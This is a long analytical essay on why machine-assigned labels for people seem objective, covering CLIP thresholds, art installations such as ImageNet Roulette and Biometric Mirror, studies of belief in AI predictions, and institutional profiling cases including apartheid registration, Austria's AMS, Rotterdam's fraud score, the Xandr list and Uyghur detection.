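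Thresholds also mean different things for different lists. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP official photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations, so the average share per occupation was a third of one per cent. With a threshold of 4 per cent, the top labels were sensible, such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The stricter threshold gave better labels, but the associations were still in the model, and a different list might have brought them to the top.

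A stricter threshold affects categories unequally. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that CLIP assigns images to some ImageNet categories far too often, and that raising the threshold could make the imbalance worse. Thresholds can also fail for one group of people, as Amazon's recommended 99 per cent did for boys and men with Down syndrome.

Letting a system abstain also makes its accuracy look better. Suppose a system sees 1,000 faces, answers for 600 and gets 540 of those right. Its maker can advertise 90 per cent accuracy, though the system gave a correct answer for only 54 per cent of the faces. If the 400 unanswered cases come mainly from one group, people in that group are more likely to face a longer wait at a border or a second look from a guard. A person then has to decide those cases, perhaps with the same stereotypes as the annotators. A buyer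 therefore needs to know, for each group, what share of cases the system answers and how accurate those answers are.

No ordinary portrait contains enough evidence that the person steals, so a system that can abstain and has well-chosen standards would reject a label like "thief" every time. Including the label on the list would then have no effect unless the system applied it by mistake.

#### Refusals that depend on wording

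Vision-language models can refuse in words, so they need no numerical cut-off, but their refusals may be as sensitive to wording as their labels. In early trials for their study of edited faces, Datta and colleagues asked a model to make people look criminal or innocent and to give them a particular identity. When that identity was Black, the model refused 79.3 per cent of requests for a criminal and 17.3 per cent of requests for an innocent person. The gap was smaller for the other identities.

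This is understandable, since pictures of Black criminals repeat a well-known slur. But the race in the request affected whether the model would answer, so anyone who studied only the finished pictures would have had a skewed sample.

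## Why machine labels look objective and what absurd labels show

A guard who reads "thief, 73.1%" on a screen can't see that the list of categories didn't include "child", or that a programmer chose the cut-off. The label may therefore seem to him to involve no human judgement. This impression is perceived objectivity, and even a wrong label can create it.

Looking objective is easy to confuse with being accurate, consistent or impartial. A label is accurate if it fits the person. A system is consistent if it always gives the same picture the same label, and impartial if it doesn't favour one group over another. Suppose a program labels everyone in a hood suspicious. It is consistent, but it is wrong about nearly everyone it labels, and it labels far more teenagers than pensioners. Its output could still look as objective as a thermometer reading. A doctor who says "I'd guess it's a virus"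 sounds less objective because she is openly using her judgement, but she may well be right.

### Mechanical objectivity

In *The Image of Objectivity*, the historians Daston and Galison (1992) trace part of this impression to nineteenth-century scientific atlases, books of pictures that showed readers what a normal liver or a particular flower looks like. Earlier atlas makers had chosen or drawn a "typical" or "ideal" specimen and took pride in the judgement this required. From the middle of the century, scientists began to treat such judgement as a temptation to resist, and they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments to keep their own theories out of the pictures. Daston and Galison call this new ideal, whose slogan was "Let nature speak for itself", mechanical objectivity.

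This ideal can conflict with accuracy. An artist who repairs a torn petal in her drawing may show the species more accurately than a photograph of the torn flower does, but she has intervened in a way the camera did not. Photography still involves some judgement, because somebody has to decide which flower to photograph and from which side. People make a similar decision when they write a category list, before the machine starts work.

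In *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein argues that statistics now has the reputation for objectivity that the camera once had. Older online profiling represented people by their clicks and purchases. Computer vision starts with measurements of the body, and its developers increasingly present the result as an already existing truth about the person.

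Two of his examples are the studies of criminality and sexual orientation. Wu and Zhang acknowledged that the difference between their criminals and non-criminals was not visible to the eye or in simple measurements of the face. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Anyone could look at Galton's composite photographs and see that they failed to show a criminal type. Wang and Kosinski's software turned each face into 4,096 scores, and nobody can tell by looking at those whether they contain information about orientation. When researchers claim that only a computer can detect a trait, readers can't check the claim by looking, which would be the easiest way. Critics of both studies instead had to ask where the photographs came from.

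Goldenfein goes further and predicts that whether people accept such results as true will not depend on accuracy, because the money and political will to use them already exist. He deliberately leaves aside whether the systems work. More usefully, he points out that people still select the input data and define what counts as an accurate output, even when the software finds its own features. The list of categories is part of that definition.

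### What might make a label look objective

A machine's label can look objective because there is no visible person to suspect of bias. If a colleague calls someone aggressive, he can ask her why, and he may remember that they quarrelled last week. *Biometric Mirror* (Wouters, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes a public display at the University of Melbourne that photographed passers-by and labelled their faces. One user told the researchers that the result "must be right" because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions". The computer had learned its conclusions from the opinions of 1,274 people recruited online. Most of the other users interviewed were more sceptical.

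A score such as "73.1%" looks more like a measurement than "probably a thief" does. Biometric Mirror displayed an exact-looking confidence value beside each label, although the label was a choice between only three rough options, "low", "average" and "high". Its makers had started with ratings from 1 to 10 but reduced the scale because they had too few pictures for some of the scores.

People may also mistake a program's confidence in a label for the amount of the trait. *Stepping Inside the Classification Cube* (Meshi and Forbes, 2020) reports that the program in its installation labelled clean-shaven men "male" with about 60 to 70 per cent confidence, and men with facial hair with above 90 per cent. A few visitors joked that a beard makes you more "manly". A guard could make the same mistake in earnest and take "suspicious, 95%" to mean very suspicious. But both installations showed every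 visitor the numbers, so the visitors' remarks can't show how much the decimals mattered.

The label "female" looks like an observation to people who don't know that the only other option was "male". A short list of options also makes high accuracy easier to reach, which makes the labels seem more objective. A longer list wouldn't necessarily seem less objective. Two hundred categories might remind people that somebody had to write them, or might look thorough.

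Some labels are so vague that they fit nearly everyone. If 80 per cent of people feel that "sociable, but needs time alone" describes them, a program that gives everyone this label will satisfy 80 per cent of its users without processing a single photograph. When people accept such general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular, psychologists call it the Barnum effect. One user of Biometric Mirror first claimed to be an introvert only "in some parts", then denied being one, and ended with "I mean, I am, it depends". The effect should be weaker for a guard, who reads labels about other people and can't search his own memory for something that fits.

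### The same fortune from three sources

Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition*, tested how readily people believe fictitious predictions about themselves. They recruited 300 people and kept the 238 who answered every question and passed the attention checks. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test, and played a game in which they invested $10,000 of pretend money over ten rounds. They then read three predictions of how they would invest in future. One supposedly came from astrology, one from their personality test and one from an AI that had analysed their play.

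In fact the researchers had written the predictions in advance. The three predictions were nearly identical except for their openings, which mentioned the Moon, a Myers-Briggs profile or "digital whispers". Half the participants read that they were rational and would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Everyone rated each prediction on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral.

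In the researchers' statistical model, the reference case is a woman with a bachelor's degree who received the flattering version. She would rate the AI prediction's validity, meaning how convincing and accurate it seemed, at an estimated 5.10. She would rate the astrological prediction 0.66 points lower and the personality test's prediction about the same as the AI's, so crediting the text to a machine gave it no advantage over crediting it to psychology.

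The unflattering version lowered the rating by 1.19 points, to about 3.9, just below neutral. This effect was larger than that of naming AI rather than astrology as the source. On average, people who read that they were impulsive were not convinced, whichever source the researchers named. Lee and colleagues mention the Barnum effect as a likely explanation, but vagueness can't fully explain the difference, because both versions were equally vague.

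Participants also rated the AI's reliability as a source 0.91 points lower than the validity of its prediction about them. This is some evidence against the idea that people believe machine labels mainly because they respect machines.

Lee and colleagues give more weight to their finding that people who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's, and that belief in the AI's prediction rose with belief in the paranormal. They call this "rational superstition". The first correlation is not very surprising, since anyone who thinks she is sensible with money would agree with the same flattering text all three times. The link with paranormal beliefs is harder to explain that way. People whose paranormal belief scores were 20 points apart differed by about 0.4 points in their belief in the AI's prediction. Paranormal belief scores in the sample ranged from 15 to 95. Analytical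 thinkers were no more sceptical than others.

The experiment did not include predictions credited to a human adviser, so it cannot show whether an invisible judge is more persuasive than a visible one. It was also about investing, and nobody was categorized or photographed.

### Which inferences from faces people accept

*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, suggests that many people are wary of such labels before they see one. The researchers recruited 3,745 people on Mechanical Turk, partly because workers there had labelled some of the most important image datasets. About half read about an advertising company that analyses social media users' portraits to choose product advertisements. The rest read about an employer that analyses application photos to help decide whom to hire. Everyone rated eight inferences the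 software might make, from 1 (strongly agree that it is acceptable) to 7 (strongly disagree), and explained each rating in writing.

The answers fell into two groups. People rejected inferences about character (intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability) for both advertising and hiring. Likability, for example, averaged 5.04 for advertising and 5.16 for hiring. Their views on inferring skin colour, gender, emotional expression and glasses depended on the use. Skin colour averaged 2.88, which is mild approval, for advertising and 4.19 for hiring.

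The written reasons explain the difference. Researchers labelled examples by hand, and a language model then sorted all 29,760 reasons. About three quarters of those who rejected the character traits argued that software can't tell such things from a face. Only 15 per cent of the objections to the other four inferences for hiring were of that kind. About half were that the information was irrelevant to the decision, and another fifth were that using it would do harm. These objections are close to the separate complaints that labels are invalid and that they are politically loaded, and people with no training in the subject distinguished between them fairly well.

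Among people who approved of inferring character from faces for hiring, 55 per cent argued only that the trait would be relevant to the job, without addressing whether a face could reveal it. One wrote that employees need to be likable and that the AI should assess this as best it could. An employer could likewise want to know a trait so much that it buys such a system without asking whether faces reveal it.

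Engelmann and colleagues tested whether their wording had influenced participants' answers. They used six words for "acceptable", including "fair" and "reasonable", and gave half the participants a dictionary definition. Neither made a noticeable difference. A later study from the same line of research, *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, reports that people who know about AI also tend to oppose such inferences.

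These results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, whose participants read a compliment addressed to them instead of judging a practice in general. Someone can believe that software can't read character and still be pleased, and half convinced, when it labels them trustworthy. Engelmann and colleagues deliberately showed no photographs or labels, so their study didn't test how people would react to a result on a screen.

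### Borges's encyclopedia

In a 1942 essay, Jorge Luis Borges described an invented Chinese encyclopedia that divides animals into fourteen kinds, including those that belong to the emperor, embalmed ones, stray dogs, those that have just broken a vase, those that look like flies from a distance, and those included in this classification. He compared it with two real schemes, one by the seventeenth-century scholar John Wilkins and one from a bibliographic institute in Brussels, which filed cruelty to animals under the same number as duelling and suicide. He concluded that every classification of the universe is arbitrary, because nobody knows what the universe is.

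Michel Foucault opened *The Order of Things* (1966) with this list and wrote that the book grew out of the laughter it provoked in him. Most of the categories, such as stray dogs, are unremarkable by themselves, but Foucault could not imagine a place where they could all stand side by side. Only the letters that label them connect them. His laughter was uneasy because the list made him wonder what connects the categories in lists that seem natural to us.

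Foucault's observation suggests defining a set of categories as absurd if no single purpose could explain why its options are alternatives to each other. Labels from an absurd set can still be correct, as when a vet labels a dog a stray, and they need not be insulting, since almost none in the encyclopedia are. Borges's conclusion is about classifications of everything, so it doesn't undermine a hospital's list of blood groups, which has a narrower purpose.

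ImageNet's categories for people, which came from a dictionary, fit the definition well. "Nonsmoker", "grinner", "Buddhist" and "orphan" are ordinary words, but as alternative labels for one photograph of a face, they have little more in common than the emperor's animals and the stray dogs.

### ImageNet Roulette

Crawford and Paglen built an app that let the public try those categories on themselves. According to their web page *ImageNet Roulette* (2019), they trained a neural network on ImageNet's pictures of people, leaving out proper names and any category with fewer than 100 pictures. When a user uploaded a photograph, the app searched it for faces and passed each one to the network. It then returned the photograph with a box around each face, a label and the label's dictionary definition. If it found no face, it labelled the whole scene.

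Some of the labels were plausible. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*, John F. Kennedy was labelled a "politician" and the broadcaster Diane Sawyer a "newsreader". Crawford and Paglen's examples include "psycholinguist", "alliterator" and "nonsmoker: a person who does not smoke tobacco". Other labels were cruel. Tabong Kima, who is African-American, uploaded a picture of himself and a friend and got "wrongdoer, offender". Julia Carrie Wong, a reporter who is biracial, got two slurs for Asian people, as Silicon Republic reported.

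Users noticed that the app tended to label white people by occupation or some other description, but often labelled people with darker skin only by race. In one picture of two presidential candidates, it called Joe Biden a "grinner" and Andrew Yang, wrongly, a "Buddhist". The pattern is plausible given what the categories contained, but the evidence for it comes from results people chose to post, and people post labels that are funny or shocking.

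Vice's *The Full Story of That Viral AI Face App* reported that many people said they felt "seen" by the app, while others pointed out how absurd, inaccurate and often racist it was. *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I.* (Newcomb, 2019) called some of the results "spot-on", citing a platinum blonde whose label referred to artificially coloured hair. In *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, Wired reporter Barber (2019) wrote that the app had labelled him a nobody, "a person of no influence", and joked, "Fair enough." Still, it's striking how easily people could find some truth in a label from a system built to show that such labels are baseless.

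#### What the artists chose

Crawford and Paglen write that the app lets the training set "speak for itself". This is almost exactly the slogan of mechanical objectivity, and it is misleading in the same way, because they chose to train on the person categories alone, to judge most pictures by the face, and to return a label with no option for "none of these". Most developers used ImageNet's competition subset, and a system trained on that could not have labelled anyone a wrongdoer. Barber similarly writes that the vast majority of the tags for people are rarely used.

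The artists did not invent the labels, however, and anyone could have built the same app for a less critical purpose. ImageNet Roulette is good evidence of what the categories contained and how software could apply them to a face, but poor evidence of how face software in general behaved in 2019.

#### What changed

Within days of the app's sudden popularity, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people, but it had already been repairing the dataset for months. The headline of Ruiz (2019), *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, still linked the removal to the app. The team contacted the website that published a similar report, *Online database ImageNet to remove 600,000 images*, to deny the connection. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* credits the app only with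 bringing "increased attention" to the concerns, which seems about right.

According to ImageNet's website, the team has now removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset, 28 more than the number that failed its two published tests. Crawford and Paglen cautiously welcomed the announcement and took the app offline on 27 September 2019. Paglen's studio says the app now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries.

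### Three other machines that label their visitors

Other artists and researchers have put visitors in front of classifiers that use different kinds of categories. *Biometric Mirror* and *Classification Cube* used categories that commercial software also uses. *The Normalizing Machine*, which Ars Electronica credits to Dan Stavy, Eran Weissenstern and Mushon Zer-Aviv, asked visitors to do the judging.

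| Work | Categories | Whose judgements | Evidence about visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Roulette | Dictionary nouns for people | Crowd workers | Posts and press reports |
| Biometric Mirror | Age, gender, race and 11 traits | 1,274 online raters | 798 interactions, 40 interviews |
| Classification Cube | Age, gender, 7 emotions, 400 actions | Whoever labelled the data for ready-made models | Remarks from some of over 2,000 visitors |
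| The Normalizing Machine | More or less "normal" | The visitors | No study reported |

#### Biometric Mirror

Biometric Mirror is the only one of the four with a proper visitor study. Wouters and colleagues trained it on 2,222 photographs that people had rated for traits such as kindness, responsibility and "weirdness". The display looked like a plain computer terminal and showed the results one at a time, three seconds apart. At the end, it prompted the user to imagine a consequence based on the label with the highest confidence. Someone labelled aggressive, for example, had to imagine the police receiving the data and monitoring their every movement.

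The researchers describe most of the predictions as close to random, with a precision of 58.7 per cent and a recall of 53.3 per cent. Precision is how often a label was correct when the system applied it, and recall is how often the system applied a label when it should have. These figures would be near chance for two equally common options. With three, chance would be a third, so the system may have matched its raters a little better than the researchers suggest. In Computerworld's *Biometric Mirror reflects AI's worrying potential*, Wouters even called the algorithm "accurate", meaning that it agreed with the ratings, but said that the information was not accurate because the ratings were subjective.

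Over 50 days, people completed 82 per cent of the 798 interactions. Most treated the machine as entertainment, laughed at their results and photographed them to compare with friends. Most also seemed to doubt its psychological judgements, and some compared it to horoscopes or phrenology. One man with a low rating for responsibility objected that he had been a carer for his disabled brother.

Users most often lost faith in the machine when it got their race plainly wrong, which was fairly common because 83 per cent of its source photographs were of white people. They could check the race label against what they knew, and when it was wrong they also distrusted the character labels, which were harder to check. Obvious errors may therefore protect people from believing errors that are harder to spot. If the system had labelled race more accurately, its nonsense about responsibility might have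 been more convincing.

Some companies missed the intended lesson of Biometric Mirror. A face recognition supplier asked to include the system in its products, and three recruitment companies got in touch about working together.

#### Classification Cube

The lists of labels in Classification Cube contained no insults, but the results were still sometimes silly. The system labelled a woman eating pizza as "playing the harmonica". It repeatedly labelled a cheerful visitor "angry", and the visitor became angry. Several women reported that it kept labelling them male, and one said she should have put on make-up to be labelled female. Visitors could watch their labels change as they moved, or compare them with those of animated figures on a second screen.

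Meshi and Forbes made no formal evaluation because they wanted visitors to feel unobserved, but they did record visitors' remarks. The women who got the wrong label complained that the machine had misjudged them, while a non-binary visitor complained that the system had no way to classify them correctly. The system's list of labels included the right one for the women, so they had no particular reason to think about the list.

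#### The Normalizing Machine

*The Normalizing Machine (Classifying Social Normalcy)* describes a work in which the visitor compares pairs of photographs and chooses the more normal person. There are five rounds, and the last pair includes the visitor's own picture. The machine then moves the visitor's face to a second wall, cuts it into eyes, nose and mouth, and matches these to historical categories once used to identify race and criminal tendencies. The setup removes one possible reason to see the labels as objective, because visitors have just judged people themselves and can't overlook the human judgment involved.

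In *What Do Normal People Look Like?*, Zer-Aviv describes a later online version that gives each participant a normality score and a place on a map of faces. He writes that men and women always form the two main clusters, with smaller ones for dark-skinned, Asian, elderly and bearded people. He thinks the maps reveal discrimination that usually hides behind the "seemingly objective black box" of AI. The same phrase appears in *NORMALIZI.NG*, Science Gallery's text for an exhibition of the work.

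The map can't support that reading. By his own description, the software places faces with similar features near each other, and participants' choices affect only the thickness of the frame around each face. So men and women would probably form separate clusters even if everyone had chosen at random. The scores would be better evidence of prejudice, but he doesn't report how they differ between groups.

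### Do absurd labels discredit sober ones?

Crawford and Paglen hoped that ridiculous labels would make people question the whole practice of classifying faces. Their idea was that someone labelled "nonsmoker" would realise that a person wrote the list of labels, and then see that a person also wrote the list containing "male" and "female". Borges used his invented encyclopedia in the same way against Wilkins and the librarians in Brussels.

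The rival hypothesis is that absurd labels make other labels look objective by contrast. After seeing "kleptomaniac" and "alliterator" in ImageNet, people would find a list of seven races modest and scientific. They would conclude that ImageNet had a bad list and that a good one would be fine.

Biometric Mirror offers the best evidence for the first hypothesis, because its users' distrust spread from one label to others. But that distrust began with an error, not an absurd category, and the interviews don't show that people came to doubt other companies' lists. Users asked for transparency about what cameras record and how the analysis works, but said little in the published remarks about who had chosen the traits. In Classification Cube, too, wrong labels mostly led people to question the machine's skill. The only recorded objection to the list itself came from someone who didn't fit any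 of its categories.

The changes to ImageNet fit the contrast hypothesis somewhat better. The team removed the offensive and hard-to-picture categories, and the press reported that it had removed a racist bias. A reader could easily assume that the remaining categories were sound, although they included "friend" and "stranger". But the team had planned the changes before ImageNet Roulette became famous, so they can't show how the app's absurd labels affected anyone's opinion. Some people felt "seen" by the app, which is a problem for both hypotheses because these people apparently didn't find their labels absurd.

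Engelmann and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing whether bad labels make others look more acceptable. Participants judged inferences about wearing glasses much more favorably than inferences about trustworthiness. Perhaps glasses and gender looked acceptable partly because the other options were so much worse. But every participant rated all eight inferences, so the results can't show whether gender would have been rated differently without likability and intelligence on the list.

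None of these experiments or exhibitions varied the length or absurdity of a category list while keeping everything else the same. A fairly simple controlled test could show everyone the same photograph with the same label, such as "female, 91.3%", and a list of the other options the software could have chosen. Four groups would see lists that were either short or long, and either ordinary or absurd. Participants would then rate how objective the label is, and how objective a similar label from another company's ordinary list is. People who saw absurd options should give the second label a lower rating than the others did if absurdity makes them notice that someone chose the categories in every list, and a higher one if it makes ordinary lists look more objective by contrast.

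The test would need a fairly large sample. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two groups at the usual level of significance. The number of people per group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.3)² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392

Four groups would need about 1,570 people, fewer than half as many as Engelmann and colleagues recruited.

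## What happens when institutions act on the categories

A gallery visitor can laugh off a silly label, but when an employment office or a police force acts on a label, it changes the person's life and often the evidence it later collects about them. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how this happens, largely through psychiatric diagnoses. In a lecture, Hacking (2020) recalls coining two slogans for it. "Making up people" means that a new classification can create a new way to be a person. The "looping effect" means that a classification can interact with the people it classifies.

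### Looping, self-fulfilling predictions and errors

Multiple personality disorder is one of Hacking's main examples. The loop runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors define the disorder and give a patient the diagnosis.
2. The patient learns what it means and begins to behave like other people who have it, while her doctors learn what to look for.
3. Her behaviour enters the medical records, where it seems to confirm the diagnosis.
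4. If patients change enough, the old definition stops fitting them. Doctors revise it, and the loop starts again.

Drabek (2010) describes the third step, in which the patient's behaviour reinforces what doctors already believed. Tsou (2025) puts more weight on the fourth step. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books), Hacking calls classified people "moving targets" because investigating them changes them.

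Tsou (2007) disputes that last claim, using schizophrenia and depression as examples of kinds with a law-like biological regularity. If he is right, patients can react to a diagnosis while the underlying condition stays the same. The objection is weaker for "Latino" or "long-term unemployed", because no such regularity keeps those categories stable.

Looping requires people to know about the category, or at least to notice how others treat them because of it, but a prediction can be self-fulfilling without their awareness. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 synthesis of research on such effects, gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient will probably die, so her doctors give her supportive treatment instead of life-saving care, and she dies. This could happen even if she were unconscious throughout. Predictions can also prevent the outcome they predict, as when a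 warning that a patient will soon be back in hospital leads to follow-up care that keeps him out.

A plain error is different again. If a clerk swaps two patients' files, the labels are wrong but the patients haven't changed, so later evidence will contradict the labels if somebody checks.

### Race classification under apartheid

Hacking's early cases were mostly kinds of deviance, but STIAS's *Making up people* (2013), a short description of his research, suggests that similar analyses help explain racial and ethnic classifications. Apartheid South Africa, which Bowker and Star studied at length, is the clearest case of a government enforcing a shifting category as if it were a fact.

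South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white. It excluded people who looked white but were generally accepted as "coloured", the official term for people of mixed descent. Officials therefore had to judge appearance and reputation, and some pushed a comb or a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stuck. They then entered the result in a national register as if it were a measurement. Bowker and Star distinguish classifying by strict criteria, which the state claimed to do, from classifying by resemblance to a typical example, which its officials mostly did.

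The legal test also helped make classifications self-fulfilling. A family classified as coloured had to live in a coloured area and send its children to coloured schools. After a few years its neighbours would accept it as coloured, which was the criterion in the test. The process became a loop because people also adjusted to the categories, some by cutting off darker relatives to pass as white, and legislators responded by changing the definition.

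Sandra Laing, a South African, had two white parents and darker skin than either. In 1966 officials reclassified her as coloured, and she had to leave her white school. The next year Parliament gave more weight to descent, and she became legally white again, though her appearance and ancestry had not changed. As an adult she applied to be reclassified as coloured. In 1985 alone, more than 1,000 South Africans officially changed race. Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act, which required people to be classified by race, in 1991.

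### Three groups of job seekers in Austria

Most institutions that profile people today start from records. In October 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a system that would use records to sort job seekers into three groups. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the system from official documents.

| Group | Forecast | Planned support |
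|---|---|---|
| A, high prospects | Over 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Less, since they would probably find work anyway |
| B, medium prospects | Everyone else | The most, including costly training |
| C, low prospects | Under 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Less, with supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS chose the time spans, and a contractor, Synthesis, built the statistical models. The models used gender, three age bands, citizenship (Austrian, other EU or non-EU), education, health impairment, care obligations, occupation, the local labour market and previous career. Several of these variables were very coarse. Health impairment was yes or no, and every occupation counted as either "production" or "service". Care obligations counted only for women, because the AMS had found that they hardly affected men's prospects.

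The origin of the cut-offs is less clear. Synthesis first wrote that it had chosen them by a statistical rule that balances two kinds of correct prediction. The AMS later said the cut-offs were set so that mistakes would collect in group B, where people would still get support. The second reason is humane, but it is a policy choice that readers of the technical paper would not have learned about.

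The models add up a number for each of a person's characteristics and turn the total, *x*, into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

An illustrative model that Synthesis published subtracts 0.14 from a person's total for being female, and this deduction caused a public outcry. If the model gives a man a 67 per cent chance of finding work soon, it gives an otherwise identical woman 64 per cent. That puts him in group A and her in group B, where she would have received more help. A similar deduction at the boundary between groups B and C would have moved her into group C, where she would have received less help.

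Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the model on records of young job seekers in Vienna. It misclassified more than 30 per cent of them, and it tended to put women in group A wrongly, which would have denied them support they needed. Synthesis had reported that 80 to 91 per cent of the people its models placed in groups A and C belonged there. The two results are hard to compare, because Synthesis gave no figure for group B and young people have short work histories. (The AMS also planned to give people under 25 full support whatever their group.)

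Putting people in Group C risked a self-fulfilling prediction. If they got less help and stayed unemployed, the forecast would look correct, and the next version of the model would be trained on their records. Austria's ombudsman board also noted that accurate forecasts of failure meant the service's help had not worked. The label could also change how people behaved, an effect called looping, because caseworkers were to tell clients their group. Someone who hears on her first day of unemployment that she has poor prospects might apply for fewer jobs.

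The AMS defended the plan by arguing that expensive programmes did little for groups A and C. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the Austrian model, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects than for people with medium ones. This finding removes the main reason for moving money away from group C.

#### A second opinion or a decision

Caseworkers were to have the final word, and they had to record when a client disagreed with their assessment. The documents that Allhutter and colleagues examined set out no formal way to demand an explanation or a correction. Allhutter and colleagues also cite a similar system in Poland, where counsellors hardly ever changed the computer's suggestion.

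Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before its use was to become compulsory. The courts then argued for five years about whether a score that a human can overrule is a decision. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), held that such a score can be a decision if it largely determines what the human does. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how caseworkers would use the scores.

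On 1 September 2025 the lower court sided with the AMS, finding that its advisers kept full authority to decide. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete everything in 2020, at a cost of around 2.5 million euros, so the tool no longer exists. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nonetheless describes the ruling as supporting its "continued use". The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said the service had acted lawfully all along and would not revive the project.

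### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave its welfare recipients, about 30,000 people, a score between 0 and 1 for their risk of fraud. It investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to show documents, but investigators entered the homes of others, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

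Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained and analyzed the model, which the city had built with help from the consultancy Accenture. The model used 315 pieces of information and consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions. The ground truth came from past investigations that the city had marked "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and the "yes fraud" cases included honest mistakes.

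Some of the 315 inputs were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance and attitude. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes, as an example, a caseworker noting that someone shows signs of low self-esteem. The caseworker may have meant that the person needed help, but the model used the comment to assess whether the person was cheating. Another input recorded a person's language, with codes for 265 languages and a "0" that city officials admitted they did not understand. People with a 0 were more likely than average to get a high score.

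According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. When the city picked people at random, it found irregularities in about 21 per cent of cases. If "more accurate" means finding 50 per cent more irregularities, 1,000 investigations would find them in about 315 cases instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be investigated needlessly.

Age affected the score more than any other factor, and younger people scored higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880.

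Rotterdam retrained the model every year, partly on cases that the model itself had selected. Groups that were investigated more would have more recorded fraud, because the city found irregularities where it looked for them. The same would happen if shop guards watched marked customers more closely. The score didn't make anyone cheat, so this is neither looping nor a self-fulfilling prediction.

Few recipients could have adjusted to the label anyway. Government-backed auditors found that citizens had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after changing its variables four times without getting rid of the bias. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, instead say it ended in 2023, after the journalists published their findings.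 The city told Lighthouse Reports that it was designing a more transparent replacement but declined to share the details.

### The Xandr list

Advertisers' categories usually have milder consequences, but there are far more of them. In *The Xandr File*, Christl (2023) describes a spreadsheet he found on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform that Microsoft had bought from AT&T. The file, dated 2021, names more than 650,000 "segments". Most are lists of digital IDs of people who supposedly share a trait, and advertisers could pay to reach those people.

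Xandr's data suppliers wrote most of this taxonomy. The Markup's *From Heavy Purchasers of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) counted 93 suppliers in the file, and companies owned by Oracle supplied more than a third of the segments. The segments range from "Dunkin Donuts Visitors" to "Neuroticism – Easily Deflated" and "I generally get a raw deal out of life". They overlap, like the animal categories in Borges's encyclopedia, and one person can be in hundreds of them.

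Even with 650,000 categories to choose from, the labels can be wrong. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for his data and found his household under "Tough Times", a segment from the credit agency Experian. Experian had once described people in that segment as older, poorer, "ethnically-diverse singles" in inner-city apartments. Bowers was married and fairly well off, and guessed that the label came from his shop's location.

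Neowin's *Privacy group NOYB files GDPR complaint against Microsoft's ad broker firm Xandr* reports that one of Xandr's suppliers listed a man as both male and female, aged anywhere from 16 to over 60, and employed, a student and looking for work. Such errors may not cost Xandr much because, as a critic pointed out in Fortune (2024), it can sell the same user as young to one business partner and as old to another.

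Bowers could see his label, but when the man with the contradictory profile asked Xandr for his data, the company replied that it could not identify him, according to noyb's *Microsoft's Xandr grants GDPR rights at a rate of 0%*. Xandr gave this answer even though its product is the ability to single people out. Its own statistics for 2022 show that it granted none of the requests people made to see or erase their data.

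Microsoft took the file down after The Markup asked about it, and Experian said that the segments reporters had sent it were out of date. According to noyb's case page, its complaint is pending, and the data protection authority said in February 2025 that it was investigating. In *Unlocking more opportunities for partners and customers through collaboration with Amazon* (2025), Microsoft Advertising announced that on 28 February 2026 it would start winding down the part of the business that advertisers use to buy space. It kept the part called Curate, and in September 2026 *From Proprietary Assets to Profitable Media Business* (2026) was still promoting it to companies with data to sell.

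### Detecting Uyghur faces

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the government has detained a great many of them. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that police elsewhere in China were using face software to pick out Uyghurs. In one month, police in the city of Sanmenxia ran 500,000 checks on whether residents were Uyghur. CloudWalk advertised a system that would raise an alarm if the number of Uyghur residents in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

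IPVM, a trade publication about video surveillance, later found similar features in documents from Hikvision, Dahua, Huawei and Alibaba. Huawei said its "Uyghur alarm" had only been a test, and Alibaba said it had removed the ethnic label from its product.

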